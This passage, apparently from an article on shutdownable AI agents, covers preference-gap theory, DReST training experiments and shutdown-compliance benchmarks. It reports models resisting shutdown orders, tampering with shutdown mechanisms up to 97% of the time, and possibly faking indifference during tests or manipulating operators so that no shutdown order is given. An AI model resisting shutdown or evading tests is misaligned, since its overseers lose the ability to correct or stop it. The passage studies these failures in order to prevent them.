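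Language models need extra care. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that they tend to collapse onto a few answers in settings that call for variety, and that they favour certain positions in multiple-choice questions. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small model's preference between continuing to run and stopping reversed in some scenarios when the order of the two answers was swapped. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* raises the possibility that different prompts bring out different modes of response, each coherent by itself. If so, the model's choices don't come from one stable ranking.

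### Choice theory and evidence from people

The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok gave this kind of test a theoretical basis in 2006. They showed that an observer can often distinguish indifference from indecision by looking at choices from several sets of options. If someone is indifferent between two options, both compare in the same way with any third option, but this is not true if there is a gap between them. For example, the agent that writes reports never chooses the standard report when a slightly better version of it is available, but it may still choose the thorough report.

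Studies of people show why repetition alone is not enough. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva published an experiment in 2017 in which subjects answered some questions several times in a row. The subjects knew the questions would repeat, yet a large majority still varied their answers. Forgetting can't explain this, but indifference, a gap or a liking for variety could. The title of a more recent study, *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, contrasts deliberate randomisation with strength of preference as explanations. The refusals to pay in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, described earlier, count against a liking for variety, since someone who likes randomising should pay a little for it.

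A learner that never runs such a test will probably mistake a gap in someone's preferences for an error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people forced to choose between options they can't compare look irrational, because they may choose A from a pair one time and B the next. If the learner treats these choices as preferences, they violate asymmetry, the rule that nobody prefers A to B and also B to A. The problem affects ordinary language models, because developers commonly train them on people's choices between pairs of answers without letting those people say that they can't compare the two.

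The mistake matters for shutdown because, in the model that Benavoli and colleagues study, a machine that considers a person fallible will stay under that person's supervision only if it also represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants. The mistake also leaves no set of utility functions for anyone to adjust, since a learner that assumes one utility function plus noise will treat incomparable options as almost equally good. Designers who want to learn a whole set should let people answer "I can't compare these", and then offer improved versions of the options to check whether the person finds them incomparable or equally good.

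### Applying the test to the shutdown button

To tell whether a compensated agent is indifferent between shutting down and carrying on or has a preferential gap, the tester should offer it acts that change the chance of the shutdown button being pressed. Asking it to choose between shutting down and carrying on doesn't work. If the tester improves carrying on by 1, the compensation for shutdown also rises by 1, so the tie remains and indifference looks like a gap.

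Suppose the agent can phone its operators, who will then press the button with probability 0.9, or email them, in which case they will press it with probability 0.1. Either way, its project is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does. The tester then improves one result of phoning by 0.1 under every member:

| Agent | Better result if not pressed | Better result if pressed |
|---|---|---|
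| Compensated separately for each act | Always phones | Still tied |
| Satisfies Neutrality | Always phones | Always phones |
| Has a gap about the press itself | Random | Random |

The second column distinguishes a gap from the other two designs. The third column distinguishes compensation from Neutrality, because only compensation cancels changes to what happens after a button press.

If an agent breaks ties by defaulting to email, it will email every time, and a tester could mistake the tie for a preference. If the tester then makes phoning slightly better according to every utility function in the set, an agent with a tie should switch to phoning. An agent that has a gap and follows the status quo rule will go on emailing.

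### Rewarding random choice between lengths

Researchers train agents for POST with a reward scheme known as Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested it on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row. It can't see or remember how long its earlier runs lasted. In the $i$-th run, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

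$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect at the length it has chosen.

The fraction $c/m$ rewards the agent for collecting a large share of what is available, so a short run with few coins can earn as much as a long run with many. The other factor reduces the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent's first two runs were long. In the third run, its reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses a long run again and by about 1.11 if it chooses a short one.

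Over 32 runs in which the agent collects everything it can, always choosing the same length earns a total of about 15.9. Choosing by coin toss before each run earns about 32.7 on average, and strict alternation earns slightly more, 32.9. The agent must therefore not remember its earlier choices, because it could then learn to alternate, and its choice in each run would be deterministic. Thornley and colleagues prove that, without this memory, any policy that earns the highest expected total chooses between the lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

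### Measuring Neutrality and Usefulness

Thornley and colleagues measure these two achievements separately. Let $L$ be the length of a run and $C$ the value of the coins the agent collects, with later coins counting slightly less. The scores are

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} \Pr(L=l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l),$$

$$\text{Usefulness} = \sum_{l} \Pr(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbf{E}(C \mid L=l)}{\max \mathbf{E}(C \mid L=l)}.$$

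The maximum is over all policies the agent could follow. With two lengths, the Neutrality score is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. If an agent splits its runs evenly and collects everything in the short runs and three quarters of what is available in the long ones, its Usefulness score is 0.875.

The Neutrality score measures only how random the agent's choice of length is, although its name is also used for the property of never accepting a loss to change the chance of shutdown. An agent that moved at random might score well, so the score alone can't distinguish a gap from noise. The Usefulness score helps because a noisy agent would also miss coins. But it doesn't count the coins an agent loses by choosing a shorter run, which is the loss Thorstad objects to.

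### Results in gridworlds

In Thornley and colleagues' main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent enters a cell with a button that adds four more. The grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and only a long run leaves time to reach the most valuable one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, over 131,072 runs each. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then collected the best coin they could reach. They averaged 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the ordinary agents.

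The reward scheme needs an estimate of $m$, which designers of a real agent may not have. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by $m$ in one grid and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten. But 0.5 is a weak standard, since an agent can reach it by choosing one length 89% of the time.

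Thornley and colleagues also use the improvement test to argue that these agents have gaps. In one grid, the agents reliably chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose randomly between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another, they chose randomly between the worse long run and the same kind of short run. A single agent that did all this could not be indifferent between the long and short runs. But the researchers trained separate agents for each grid, so these results don't establish any one agent's preferences.

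Cullen and colleagues trained single agents on 976 grids and used another 200 for the final test. They split their basic designs between training and testing before adding rotated and reflected versions, so that no test grid was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid. In the final test, DReST agents scored about 0.75 for Neutrality with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another, while ordinary agents scored zero with both. The DReST agents also scored 0.74 for Usefulness with each algorithm, against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

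An early language-model experiment in the same project comes closer to an improvement test on one agent. The model could collect a coin in a short run or a more valuable one in a long run, and the difference in value varied from 1 to 25. It chose the short run in 564 of 1,000 test cases and the long run in 436, and it always took the most valuable coin available at the length it chose. Its Neutrality score on individual prompts averaged 0.97. An indifferent agent could not have stayed so close to an even split while the difference in value varied that much.

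### From random choice to refusing to pay

For safety, it matters more whether an agent trained on choices between definite lengths will refuse to accept a lower score at every length in order to change the chance of shutdown. In a revised version of the experiment, Cullen and colleagues trained two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a better and a worse option at each of two lengths. They then tested the models on new kinds of task, and on 500 prompts in which the model could make a longer run more likely. Doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length, so an agent with the Neutrality property would refuse.

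| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers. A tester with this access wouldn't need thousands of repetitions for the improvement test. A Neutrality score also needs context, because the table shows that Llama scored 0.709 before any DReST training.

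The fall in attempts to influence shutdown is the best evidence so far that the training carries over. If the models had merely become more random, their probability of interfering would have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen's fell from above 0.5 to below it, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further. An earlier test was less convincing because training reduced the rate at which a smaller model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%, about what random choice would produce. Even in the newer test, the trained models gave costly interference an average probability of between a fifth and a third, whereas the theory requires zero.

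Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so improved the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when doing so carried no penalty. Llama still tended to avoid it in both cases, so it may have learned partly to avoid the option itself, which would be safe in this test but isn't Neutrality.

None of these experiments trains an agent with a set of separately compensated utility functions, but the same gridworlds could be used for a first attempt. One utility function could count red coins and the other blue coins, and the agent's actions could affect the chance that a shutdown button is pressed. The designers would measure how many coins of each colour the agent collects in runs without a press, and use the averages as compensation. If the totals have a standard deviation of 3 coins, it takes 900 runs to bring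 the standard error of an average down to 0.1. The designers could then check whether the agent ever gives up coins of both colours to change the chance of a press. Choosing the reward would be harder, because reinforcement learning normally uses a single number, and any fixed exchange rate between red and blue coins would complete the agent's preferences.

### How current language models respond to shutdown requests

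No developer is known to have built current language models to either design, but their behaviour shows what a reviewer has to test for. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model does when a shutdown request is inserted into a recording of an agent at work. It covers seven models on two sets of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Six kinds of request were inserted at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

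Most requests succeeded. The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The averages conceal large differences between models, and the results changed considerably when Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its work, where stopping would be the mistake. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

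| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops on fake requests, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

If a model readily obeys requests without being able to check who sent them, an outsider can easily stop it. Part of what looks like resistance is therefore doubt about the sender's authority. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, though few of these models used the signature check. Doubt doesn't explain all of the resistance, because 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed the signature. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat cases,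 the model said that the task came first. In one test on another dataset, Kimi took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry.

The experiment with maths problems described earlier found much more resistance, in a setting where the models could tamper with the shutdown mechanism. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report that some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The 72% given earlier for Grok 4 was for an instruction in the user's message. Most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence. Thorstad notes that telling Grok 4 to put shutdown above every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the resistance entirely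 with clearer instructions. They attribute the resistance to ambiguity and conflicting goals, but don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

These experiments test different parts of the shutdown problem. ShutdownMod measures whether a model obeys a shutdown order it has already received. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operators into never giving the order would get a perfect score. Compensation is meant to remove the motive for such manipulation, so a good ShutdownMod result is little evidence of whether compensation works.

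Behavioural tests are also less useful if the model suspects it is being tested. An agent that wants to keep running could act as if it were indifferent to shutdown until the test ended. Monitoring the agent after release may not make up for this. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening.

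More realistic tests can help. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average estimates were 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts from real use. So outside judges find the SWE-chat tests hard to recognise, though the model under test might notice something they miss.

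### A reviewer's checklist

For an agent whose utility functions designers have compensated separately, a reviewer could check the following before approving it:

- All members use the same probabilities for everything that affects the value of carrying on. They may differ about how likely a press is.
- The designers calculated the compensation from what the agent actually does when nobody presses the button. The reviewer should compare the compensation with fresh runs, member by member, and repeat the comparison after the agent settles on a plan.
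- The agent has one written decision rule for cases where the members disagree, and follows it across whole plans instead of choosing afresh at each step.
- When options tie, the agent's default leaves the button alone and gives its operators honest answers.
- In the improvement test, a slight improvement under every member settles the choice between acts that differ only in the chance of a press.
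- The agent obeys an order once it arrives, including when its task is almost finished, and ignores orders from people who have no authority to give them.
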